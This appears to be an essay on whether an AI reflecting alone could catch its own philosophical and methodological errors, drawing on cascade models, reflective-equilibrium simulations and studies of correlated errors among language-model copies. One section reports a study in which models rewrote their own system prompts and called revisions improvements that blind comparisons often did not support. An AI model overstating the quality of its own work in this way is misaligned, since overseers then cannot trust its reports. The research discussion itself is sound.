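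The first two philosophers are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance of a false consensus is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If 101 philosophers with equally good impressions voted without seeing each other's verdicts, the majority would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

Philosophers publish their arguments as well as their conclusions, so readers can check the reasoning. They are also reluctant to settle philosophical questions by trusting experts. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) argues that this reluctance is hard to reconcile with how they have divided the big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones, as though they meant to rely on each other's findings. Cascades are probably most likely where philosophers rely on each other, as when a specialist in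 ethics needs a view about the nature of probability and adopts whichever one seems to have won the debate.

A community can also agree too early because its members share their evidence too well. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, modelled this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), using research on stomach ulcers as his historical example. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

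In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two treatments without knowing how often either works. Each scientist keeps two numbers for each treatment, α and β, which are roughly the successes and failures counted so far. She expects the treatment to succeed at a rate of α ÷ (α + β). In every round, she gives a group of patients the treatment with the higher expected rate. She then adds each treatment's new successes to its α and new failures to its β, using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

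An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Everyone knows that an old treatment works for 50% of patients. A new one works for 55%, but nobody knows this yet. Three doctors begin with α = 3 and β = 2 for the new treatment, so they expect it to work 60% of the time. Each tries it on ten patients. Six of the first doctor's patients recover, four of the second's and three of the third's. With a true rate of 55%, 13 or fewer recoveries out of 30 would happen by chance about one time in seven.

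- If all three share their results, each now expects a success rate of (3 + 13) ÷ (5 + 30), or 46%. They all go back to the old treatment, and since nobody uses the new one any more, they never find out that it was better.
- If the first doctor hears only from the second, she expects (3 + 10) ÷ (5 + 20), or 52%, and carries on with the new treatment. Her later results will probably be better, and the second doctor will hear about them and may return to it.

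In Zollman's simulations, groups whose members each communicated with only a few others took longer to settle on a treatment, but they chose the better one more often than groups in which everyone communicated with each other. Scientists who held their initial beliefs so firmly that new results hardly changed them did well with full communication. But when scientists were both this stubborn and poorly connected, the group often failed to agree in the time available.

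The effect is less general than it first appeared. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found it only when the problem was difficult, with few scientists, little data per round and two treatments that were almost equally good. In easier cases, full communication was just as accurate as limited communication, and faster. The scientists in the model also learn from whether patients recover. A philosopher who sticks with an unpopular theory collects no such data to win over the others, so early agreement on a mistake might last even longer in philosophy, but Zollman's simulations cannot confirm that.

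These models show that a community can do worse than it should, but they don't make reflecting alone look safer. Cascades and premature agreement occur because people stop acting on separate evidence or stop pursuing different options. An AI reflecting alone has no famous colleague to defer to, but it also lacks separately formed judgements from the start. If these are the main ways philosophical communities go wrong, the natural remedy is to make critics more independent of each other rather than to remove them.

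### Whether philosophy is a special case

According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Williamson regards philosophy as a science that pursues knowledge as mathematics does and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. He rejects the idea that it is a failing exception among them. In his view, it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than through a series of visionary leaps. Chalmers cites Williamson's claim that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964. He agrees, but says that most of the new knowledge concerned smaller questions.

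*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* concludes that, on Williamson's view, AIs able to automate the other sciences should also be able to automate philosophy. Philosophy's methods overlap with those of the other sciences, and if progress comes in small steps, many instances of an AI could work on separate parts of a problem. This suggests that an AI could be good at philosophy, but not that it could do without critics. The thousands of researchers who contribute to a science also referee each other's papers and try to repeat each other's results. If philosophy works the same way, a lone AI could produce the contributions but would lack independent people to check them.

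Dai doubts that philosophy is like the other sciences. In 2023 he argued that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two seem to use different methods, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques suited both equally well. One reply to the piece on Williamson adds that logic and set theory give an imperfect formal account of mathematics, and that science has something similar, but philosophy has nothing close. Another says that physicists and mathematicians can fix their basic terms and move on, while philosophers also have to study how people form concepts. The piece concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

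If Dai is right, nobody knows which parts of the human process correct errors, so nobody knows which parts an AI could safely drop. He and the sceptic agree that philosophers make slow progress. The sceptic concludes that an AI loses little by working without critics, while Dai thinks that even slow correction may be hard to replace.

How much slow correction matters depends partly on the time available. Suppose critics remove only 5% of the remaining errors in each generation, which is as weak as the sceptic could reasonably claim. After forty generations, or about a thousand years, 87% of the original errors would be gone. Philosophers would also have made new errors, so the real gain would be smaller. But a rate of correction that looks negligible over the eleven years between the two surveys could matter a great deal to a civilisation that puts off irreversible decisions. It would matter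 much less if an AI had to act on its conclusions within a few years, because human critics would also have removed few errors by then.

### Disagreement as a limit on damage

Disagreement among philosophers might still be useful even if the sceptic is also right about the long run and it never brings them any closer to the truth. It makes it difficult for everyone to act on the same mistake.

Some philosophers hold a view close to that of the AI that concludes that only pleasure has value. In the 2020 survey, 12.7% of those who answered the question about well-being thought that how well a person's life goes depends only on their pleasure or experiences. Over half thought that it depends on a list of goods, which might include friendship and knowledge. If the first group is wrong, the consequences are currently limited, because its members can write books, advise governments and live by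 their theory, but they have to deal with a majority who reject it.

If an AI were exactly as likely to adopt the pleasure theory as a philosopher in the survey, and also controlled most of civilisation's resources, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that the theory would govern nearly everything. This could be worse than the theory having an eighth of the influence for certain. A sceptic could reply that the expected influence is the same in both cases, but the harm need not be proportional to the influence. If an eighth of people neglect friendship, the world still has plenty of it, along with people who can argue for its value and perhaps win the others back. A world designed entirely around pleasure might have no friendship and nobody to argue for it.

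This argument doesn't require critics to be good at finding the truth, so most of the evidence about convergence doesn't count against it. But disagreement doesn't protect against mistakes that all sides share. Aristotle defended slavery, and hardly any ancient philosophers called for its abolition, though they disagreed with him about a great deal. Disagreement also holds back true theories as well as false ones, so if the pleasure theory is correct, the majority who reject it are keeping it from being adopted. And disagreement limits damage only while power is divided, since a ruler who follows one school can ignore the others.

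An AI could reproduce some of this protection by dividing its efforts among several theories in proportion to its confidence in each. But it would use its own method to set those proportions. If it overrated simplicity and so became 98% confident that only pleasure has value, it would give all the other theories together 2% of its effort.

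## Whether early errors of method grow or fade

How confident an AI becomes in a mistaken theory depends partly on whether its initial errors grow or fade as it keeps reflecting. A reasoner can undo its earlier mistakes through later revisions. In a group, people who err in different directions can also bring the average view closer to the truth. An AI that reflects alone has to rely mainly on its own revisions, unless its copies err in different directions.

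### A simple model

Let e be the size of an error of method, such as how far an AI overrates simplicity, and suppose the AI revises its method in rounds. The error after each round is:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + u(t), where a = g − c

Here g is how much of its current error the AI carries into its revised method. At g = 1 the error stays the same, and at g = 1.1 it grows by a tenth. Outside critics remove a share c of the error, and u is a new random error with standard deviation s. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how these quantities interact, since nobody has measured g for a philosopher or an AI.

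| Situation | a | Starting error of 1 after 20 rounds | Spread from fresh errors after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1.1, no critics | 1.1 | 6.7 | 14.5s |
| g = 1, no critics | 1 | 1 | 4.5s |
| g = 0.95, no critics | 0.95 | 0.36 | 3.0s |
| g = 1.1, critics remove 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.7s |

Fresh errors can come from anything that varies between rounds, such as how the AI phrases a question. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 verdicts on moral dilemmas from four language models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial rewording but changed when the story was told from a different point of view. Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, which suggests that open philosophical questions would produce many fresh errors. If a is 1, these errors accumulate for as long as the AI keeps reflecting.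 If a is 0.8, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the spread levels off near 1.7s.

New errors may also be biased in one direction. If something in the AI's training adds 0.1 to the error in every round, the error settles at 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 0.5, when a = 0.8, and at 2 when a = 0.95.

Someone who thinks human critics achieve little would object that 0.3 is far too high. If critics removed only 0.05 per round, the error would still grow to about 2.7 in twenty rounds at g = 1.1. But even weak criticism can matter a great deal if g is only slightly above 1. At g = 1.02, the error would grow to about 1.5 in twenty rounds without critics, but shrink to about 0.5 with them.

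Speed helps an AI if g is below 1. At g = 0.95 it would need about 87 rounds without critics to shrink its error as much as twenty rounds at a = 0.8 would, and a fast AI might finish those in an afternoon. If g is above 1, speed makes things worse, because critics may not keep up. Suppose each round multiplies the error by 1.1 without criticism and by 0.8 with it. Criticism in every third round would just about contain the error, since 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.8 is 0.97, but with criticism only in every fourth round the error would grow.

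### What moves g above or below 1

If an AI copied its method unchanged at each revision, g would be 1. A faulty method may lead the AI to prefer methods with more of the same fault, which adds k to g. Other parts of its reasoning may expose the fault, which subtracts d. So g = 1 + k − d, and without critics the error grows whenever k is larger than d.

The AI that overrated simplicity had a high k, because it used its preference for simple explanations to decide how much that preference should count. An AI that trusts its intuitions too much could have the same problem if it finds it intuitive that intuitions are reliable. An AI's k also rises when it counts its earlier conclusions as successes for the method that produced them.

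Many faults have little influence on how an AI judges methods. Suppose an AI gives too little weight to arguments in old-fashioned English. This habit will hardly ever affect how it reviews its own reasoning, so k is close to zero. The AI may also notice that a modern paraphrase persuades it where the original did not, which increases d. Such an error would probably fade without outside help.

The equation omits an upper limit on the error. An AI cannot give judgements about cases less than zero weight, so this kind of error stops growing once the AI ignores those judgements completely. Its method may then be very stable, and an observer who checked only whether it had stopped changing would find nothing wrong.

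### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have simulated agents that reach reflective equilibrium alone, which gives some idea of what happens to early differences. In the examples that Beisbart and colleagues ran, a topic consists of seven sentences and their negations, and valid arguments connect some of them. The agent begins with a set of commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and looks for a theory that implies them. It scores each combination of theory and commitments with the formula:

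Z = α₁·account + α₂·systematicity + α₃·faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Systematicity is higher when the theory derives many sentences from few principles, and faithfulness is higher when the agent keeps its initial commitments. The score is a weighted average of the three. The agent picks the best-scoring theory for its commitments, then the best-scoring commitments for that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops.

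In one example, sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The agent starts out accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. As principles, sentences 1 and 2 each account for three of these commitments, but they contradict each other, and the situation is symmetrical, so chance decides which one the agent adopts. If it adopts sentence 1, it keeps 4 and rejects 6, and if it adopts sentence 2, it keeps 6 and rejects 4. The same agent can therefore reach opposite views on two of its original five commitments.

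Despite such ties, most agents did well by their own standards. The agent reached the highest score available to it in 95% of 500 runs with random starting commitments, and in 88% of 500 runs when Beisbart and colleagues varied the weights instead.

However, the weights are a large part of the agent's method, and the agent never revises them. An agent that gives systematicity too much weight will still raise its score, because it calculates the score with the faulty weights. The proof that the score never falls therefore applies to both good and bad methods. The model shows how a fixed method affects early beliefs, but we cannot use it to determine whether g is above 1.

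Reflective equilibrium does not require fixed weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgements at all levels of generality, including abstract conditions on what a moral conception should be like. A reasoner could therefore also adjust its own preference for simplicity, though it would still need some standard for doing so.

Later simulations with the same model compared agents that started from different commitments, using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments with two random starting points each. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium, in which the agent has the best possible score and its theory implies exactly what it is committed to. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) the two equilibria were the same.

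Agreement looks more common by the looser standard of compatibility. Among pairs in which both agents reached full equilibrium, the share with compatible views rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. Many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves, which automatically made them incompatible with every other position. Reflection removed those contradictions, so some of the rise has little to do with the agents moving closer together.

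In another set of simulations, agents started from every possible combination of commitments on each of 30 sets of arguments. A median of 870 starting points per set led to a full equilibrium, and these led to a median of only 22 different outcomes. So reflection eliminated most of the variety. But in every set, agents accepted each sentence in some outcomes and rejected it in others.

Agents that gave more weight to systematicity reached compatible views more often. This is a problem for using agreement to detect errors of method. Two AIs that both overrated simplicity would tend to agree more because of that shared error, without being any closer to the truth.

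These percentages may not apply beyond the simulations. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They drew no general conclusion about how well any version performs. The weights also affect how much of a reasoner's starting point survives. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* takes up the old objection that the method preserves too much of it. Beisbart and colleagues answer that it will do so to the extent that faithfulness to the starting point is given weight.

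### How small choices add up

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which ten agents consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no answers, and a principle is a central case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it.

Suppose the topic is which promises are binding, and the questions are whether the speaker was free, meant it, had someone relying on it, and used the word "promise". An agent's central case is yes, yes, yes, no, and it allows one difference. It then considers someone who promised under pressure (no, yes, yes, yes). This differs in two places, so the principle says that the promise is not binding, but the agent feels that it is. Changing either the first or the last answer in the central case would fix the problem:

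- If the agent changes the last answer, the central case becomes yes, yes, yes, yes. A free, sincere and explicit promise that nobody relied on will then count as binding.
- If the agent changes the first answer, the central case becomes no, yes, yes, no. The promise that nobody relied on now differs in three places, so it will not count as binding.

Agents could also adjust the limit, suppress the feeling or postpone the case. When the ten agents started from different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Even agents with the same starting principle and the same intuitions could reach different equilibria, and they diverged more when they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict required another choice. They tended to reach few equilibria only when they also shared things like the order of the cases, a preferred way of resolving conflicts and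 a ranking of which features mattered most.

This resembles fresh errors accumulating at a = 1. The agents cannot change a principle in a way that overturns a case they have already decided, so an early choice limits all later ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made this rule to guarantee that every agent would reach an equilibrium. An AI that could reopen old cases might do better. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also suspect that agents who talked to each other would agree much sooner, but they did not test this.

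In both models, reflection also always ends, but real reflection may not. A forum comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, suggests that a person's conclusions might keep shifting among several positions as the person revisits old arguments.

### What coherence cannot reveal

Reflective equilibrium tests beliefs by whether they fit together, so it has trouble detecting an error that affects all of them. Suppose an AI's training leads it to give animal suffering a tenth of the weight it deserves. The AI concludes that factory farming is fine if it makes meat slightly cheaper, that companies may test cosmetics on rabbits, and that a city may poison its pigeons to save on cleaning. These judgements fit each other and the principle that animal suffering counts for little.

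The problem is easy to see in symbols. Let each judgement be j = x + b + n, where x is the right answer, b is an error that all the judgements share and n is a random slip. The difference between two judgements is then:

j₁ − j₂ = (x₁ − x₂) + (n₁ − n₂)

The shared error b cancels when one judgement is subtracted from another. The AI may find slips by comparing its judgements with each other, but it will never find b this way. Testing for coherence is more complicated than subtraction, but it also compares the AI's beliefs only with each other.

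Few errors affect every belief equally, though. The same AI may have read thousands of affectionate stories about dogs, and so judge that kicking a dog for fun is seriously wrong. That judgement conflicts with what it thinks about pigeons, which gives it reason to suspect an error. But it could remove the conflict by giving up the judgement about the dog. In another of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, the agent starts out accepting sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5, although 2 rules out 4. It drops sentence 2 because sentence 1 accounts for 3, 4 and 5. The AI might likewise drop its one sound judgement because it conflicts with the rest.

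If the AI discounted the suffering of fish only because it believed they feel no pain, experiments could correct it. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends that the background theories in a reflective equilibrium rest on evidence largely independent of the moral judgements they assess. That would help, but an AI may have learned both from the same texts. And if it accepts every fact about animal pain and still gives that pain a tenth of the proper weight, no experiment will correct it.

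Another proposal is to remove bad judgements before reflection begins. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can reach reasonable commitments without a strong filter of this kind. A filter might make little difference for an AI reflecting alone, because the AI would have to apply it by its own standards, which would probably let through the judgements about farming, rabbits and pigeons.

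### Models that rewrite their own principles

Researchers have begun to observe language models revising principles they wrote themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it was finished. Stroganov asked the model to improve itself in some runs, asked it to make itself happier in others, and set no goal in others. Nearly all the runs had a limit of 20 versions.

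The models stopped on their own in 31 of 54 runs, and whether they stopped depended more on the model than on the goal. To test whether the changes in the self-improvement runs were real improvements, Stroganov had five of the models answer their own test questions again under an old prompt and the prompt that replaced it. Each model, still using the old prompt, then compared the answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. A preference counted only if the model kept it when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

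| Model | Runs in which it stopped, out of 9 | New prompt better | New prompt worse | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Across all 76 comparisons, the new prompt did better in 18, worse in 16 and made no reliable difference in 42. The models had adopted every new prompt as an improvement. GPT-4o described one revision as a "remarkable evolution", though the revision kept the same eight sections and mostly changed adjectives and headings. Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result a genuine step forward.

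GPT-5.1 comes closest to an error that grows. Its self-improvement prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, but the judge repeatedly preferred the shorter answers that the earlier prompts produced. The model seems to have mistaken added structure for progress, and it did not catch this in its reviews. The two Claude models did better, but they rejected around 70% of their drafts and stopped so early that most of their wins came from the first prompt they wrote. The six later changes they made in the audited runs were about as likely to hurt as to help.

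The model judged these comparisons itself, so the results show only whether it would endorse its revisions when it could not tell which answer was newer. It often did not endorse them. The results would not have revealed an error in the standard it used to compare the answers.

Stroganov also found that all six models kept returning to honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a GPT-4o run that he extended to 101 versions. This is mild evidence against runaway growth. But the prompts record what the models wrote about their values, which may differ from how they act. The models' parameters also stayed the same, so their original training could keep leading them back to the same values. An AI that retrained itself on its own conclusions would lose that protection.

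A process can also settle down without correcting anything. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each. At the model's default settings, the average edit size closely followed 0.0585·e^(−0.923t) + 0.007, so apart from a small remainder the edits shrank by about 60% per round. Another model compared versions of ten abstracts and preferred the final one every time. But the researchers instructed GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and result, so a false claim in the original would still have been there after ten rounds. In the growth model, too, an error that carries over unchanged produces no visible change from round to round.

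### Staying uncertain about one's method

An AI could limit the damage by staying uncertain about its method. In the simplicity example, the verdict on friendship flips at a penalty of 1 per principle, so an AI that claimed to know only that the right penalty lies between 0.8 and 1.2 would leave that question open. It would still recognise a duty to keep promises, which holds anywhere in that range. The uncertainty helps only if the range includes the right value, and an AI that was sure the penalty lay between 1.05 and 1.15 would gain nothing.

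The AI could also limit how far its revisions take it from its original method. Suppose that after each round it adopts the average of its revised method and its original one. With g = 1.1 and a starting error of 1, the error then levels off at about 1.1 instead of reaching 6.7, though the original error remains. But if g were 0.8, so that reflection was working well, the same precaution would make the error level off at about 0.83 when it could have fallen to 0.01. The AI would have to decide how cautious to be without knowing whether reflection was increasing or reducing its error.

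Keeping a record of rejected options is less demanding. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the document setting out an AI's principles should mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and preserve rejected positions. The proposal involves a committee of people, but an AI could keep similar notes on its own methods. If the AI that overrated simplicity had noted that its decision to stop consulting cases was contested, it would at least have had a record to return to.

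The AI would still have to use its own method to judge how likely each candidate is to be right. A precaution can also preserve an error. For example, an AI might promise to do whatever a wiser version of its original self would want, and define "wiser" as knowing more while keeping the same rules of probability. If it later found good reasons to change those rules, its promise would prevent it from acting on them.

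Uncertainty may be most useful for deciding when to wait. If the methods an AI considers plausible lead to different conclusions about an irreversible step, it can postpone that step and continue with actions that are acceptable under all of them. Waiting will not correct its method unless it learns something new in the meantime.

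## Whether many copies of one AI can check each other

An AI that puts off an irreversible step could use the time to consult its copies. If a million of them examined an argument separately, the majority's verdict could be far more reliable than a single copy's, depending on how much the copies' mistakes differ.

### Why numbers help only when errors differ

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority vote can be, a result now called Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose eleven people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The majority will then be right about 75% of the time. With 101 voters, this rises to about 98%.

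Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters who err independently and do better than chance. If eleven voters are each right 60% of the time but always vote alike, the majority is also right 60% of the time. If they err independently but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

Copies of an AI can fail both requirements at once. Suppose each copy is right about 60% of the time, averaged over two kinds of question. On 70% of questions the AI's standards work well, and each copy is right 80% of the time. On the other 30% its standards favour the wrong answer, and each copy is right only 13% of the time. A vote among eleven copies corrects most of the occasional slips and is right about 69% of the time. A vote among a million copies would be right only about 70% of the time, because the majority is nearly always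 wrong on the second kind of question. The size of the majority wouldn't reveal these errors, since 87% of the copies would agree on the wrong answers and only 80% on the right ones.

For numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how much a group is worth. Let r be the error correlation, the degree to which two reasoners are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. When N equally good reasoners average their estimates, the variance of the average error is (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N times that of one reasoner. With independent errors it would be 1 ÷ N. The effective number of reasoners, meaning how many independent ones would be as informative as the group, is therefore:

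N_eff = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

Thirty reasoners with r = 0.2 are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones. Researchers have measured r = 0.906 for copies of small language models, and at that value thirty reasoners are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, so even a million copies at r = 0.906 would be equivalent to only about 1.1.

Even this can be too generous, because a correlation does not reflect an error that is the same on every question. If thirty of Popper's Crusoes all record every star 0.8 seconds late, give or take a small random error unrelated to the others' random errors, then r is 0 and the formula gives thirty independent observers. Averaging their times removes most of the random error, but the result is still about 0.8 seconds late.

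### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two different models choose the same wrong answer. It uses two public collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time in the first collection, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In the second, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

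Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, the most capable AIs would be the least able to correct each other. But the researchers note that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might also choose the same one.

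Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

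In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions about real events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

The contrast with people is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Spiro takes the human range from a 2014 study rather than measuring it on the same questions. The error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everybody gives everybody a similar error. Two forecasters who said 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any faulty reasoning. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them.

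None of these studies compares copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) did so in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Each model answered each question about 350 times, so the researchers could separate the error common to all of a model's answers to a question from the variation between those answers.

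The correlation was 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. In the median case, teams of thirty copies had an average error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the copies' errors on each question had been independent and equally likely to go either way. The copies answered separately, so they did not influence each other. They shared the same mistaken tendency on each question, and once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on that question, what remained was uncorrelated.

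Copies help more when their answers vary more. On 15 questions about how many objects were in a container, teams of thirty copies of one model cut the error by almost 22%, but the median model's teams cut it by only about 2%. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only fairly small models, with extended reasoning switched off. A frontier model that thinks for an hour might vary more from run to run, or it might reach the same wrong conclusion more consistently.

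The table applies the formula to these measurements. They come from different tasks, so the table gives a rough idea of the scale, not a ranking.

| Reasoners | r | 30 are worth | Limit for any number | Source of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, low estimate | 0.1 | 7.7 | 10 | Cited by Spiro |
| Human forecasters, high estimate | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | Cited by Spiro |
| Different small models, Fermi questions | 0.591 | 1.65 | 1.7 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
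| Different large models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Spiro |
| Copies of one small model, Fermi questions | 0.906 | 1.10 | 1.1 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |

People don't always err independently either. Teams of researchers built the models that forecast the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States, and *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) estimates that combining their forecasts reduced the error by 34%. If the errors had been unbiased and independent, combining the forecasts could have reduced it by 97%. Human critics who went to the same graduate schools and read the same journals may likewise be equivalent to a smaller number of independent critics. But even using the high estimate for human forecasters, thirty of them are equivalent to almost three times as many independent reasoners as thirty copies of a small model.

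### Measuring agreement without an answer key

All these studies use questions with known answers, so the researchers could identify errors. Nobody has an answer key for ethics, so researchers can't calculate r for ethical questions. They can measure how often models agree, but models may agree because they share a mistake or because they are all correct.

It's also hard to guess whether r would be higher or lower in philosophy. It could be lower, since models often miss factual questions because they all lack some fact, and a lack of facts is rarely the main problem with a philosophical argument. Van Nuenen also found that verdicts on moral dilemmas change with how the dilemma is told, which would make copies less alike. But an error of method affects every copy on every question where the faulty habit matters. That could make r high, or produce a constant error that r doesn't measure.

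On simple moral questions, models agree with each other slightly more than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short cases to human annotators and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Two models gave the same verdict 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for two people.

The reasons they gave differed more. For everyday cases, participants who judged an act wrong picked one or more principles from a list of ten, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two participants by dividing the number of principles that both picked by the number that at least one of them picked. If one picks harm and honesty and the other picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. The overlap averaged 0.69 between the models and 0.42 between the people.

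Agreement on reasons may be more worrying for error correction than agreement on verdicts. Two people who condemn the same act for different reasons will probably disagree about a later case where only one of the reasons applies, and then each has a chance to correct the other. Models that also share their reasons would tend to keep agreeing. But the study had only five annotators, none of its cases was a deep philosophical problem, and the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict.

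Models from different companies also share broader philosophical views. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 questions on topics such as human nature, knowledge and the purpose of life. The models agreed on about half of the 119 positions on offer. They differed most on a few subjects, including whether morality has a transcendent source and whether the group comes before the individual. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B put the group first. Nobody has given this questionnaire to a comparable group of people, so we can't tell whether eight philosophers would have agreed less.

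According to Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take*, the philosopher David Freeborn put the questions from Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers to a variety of models. He found that most of the models often agree with each other even where philosophers tend to disagree. A panel of current models would therefore lack some of the opponents that any large philosophy department could supply, though the agreement does not show that the models are wrong.

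A model can also turn a mild preference among people into a near certainty. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that larger models mostly share people's overall preferences but apply them almost without exception, while people's answers are more graded. If 70% of people would spare one group but nearly every copy of a model would, polling the copies would hide the other 30% of people, who might have a good objection.

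### Trying to make copies differ

The simplest way to make copies of a model disagree is to add randomness by raising its temperature, which makes it choose less probable words more often. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0, the spread of the copies' estimates grew more than fourfold, but the error of a team of ten changed by only about 1%. The added randomness scattered the estimates around the same wrong value, so averaging them removed the scatter but not the error.

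A developer could instead tell each copy to be a different person. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers and had them answer the 2020 survey in character. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' answers. The models also gave specialists in the same field much the same views. Training one of the models on philosophers' real answers reduced the variance of its answers from 0.042 to 0.028, further below the real philosophers' 0.062.

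An older experiment had a similar result. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025), GPT-3.5-turbo played 535 physicists and philosophers of science who had rated statements such as "Electrons exist" from 0 to 100. The model's average rating for each statement was usually within ten points of the real average. But the real people's ratings were often near one end of the scale or spread over all of it, while the imitations' ratings clustered around the middle of their range. The imitations' views were also more coherent than the people's.

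We should expect part of this loss from any good guesser. If 60% of ethicists believe in moral facts and a profile includes only that someone is an ethicist, the best guess is that they believe in moral facts. The guesses for all ethicists will then agree, though 40% of them will be wrong. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) considers it a probable but neglected explanation for why simulated people vary so little that training for accuracy rewards a model for giving each group's most common view. A fuller description of each philosopher might therefore restore some of the variety, but it would have to include the unusual views, and an AI reflecting alone would have to invent those itself.

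How much an instruction changes a model's philosophical positions depends on its wording. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues told models "You are a philosopher", few answers changed. A 171-word prompt that set out a contemplative outlook, with ideas such as emptiness and boundless care, shifted more than half of the positions. The largest shifts were towards views expressed in the prompt, such as that truth is relative and nature is conscious. So a prompt can lead copies to conclusions they would not have reached by default, but the experiment did not test whether it also changes how they judge arguments.

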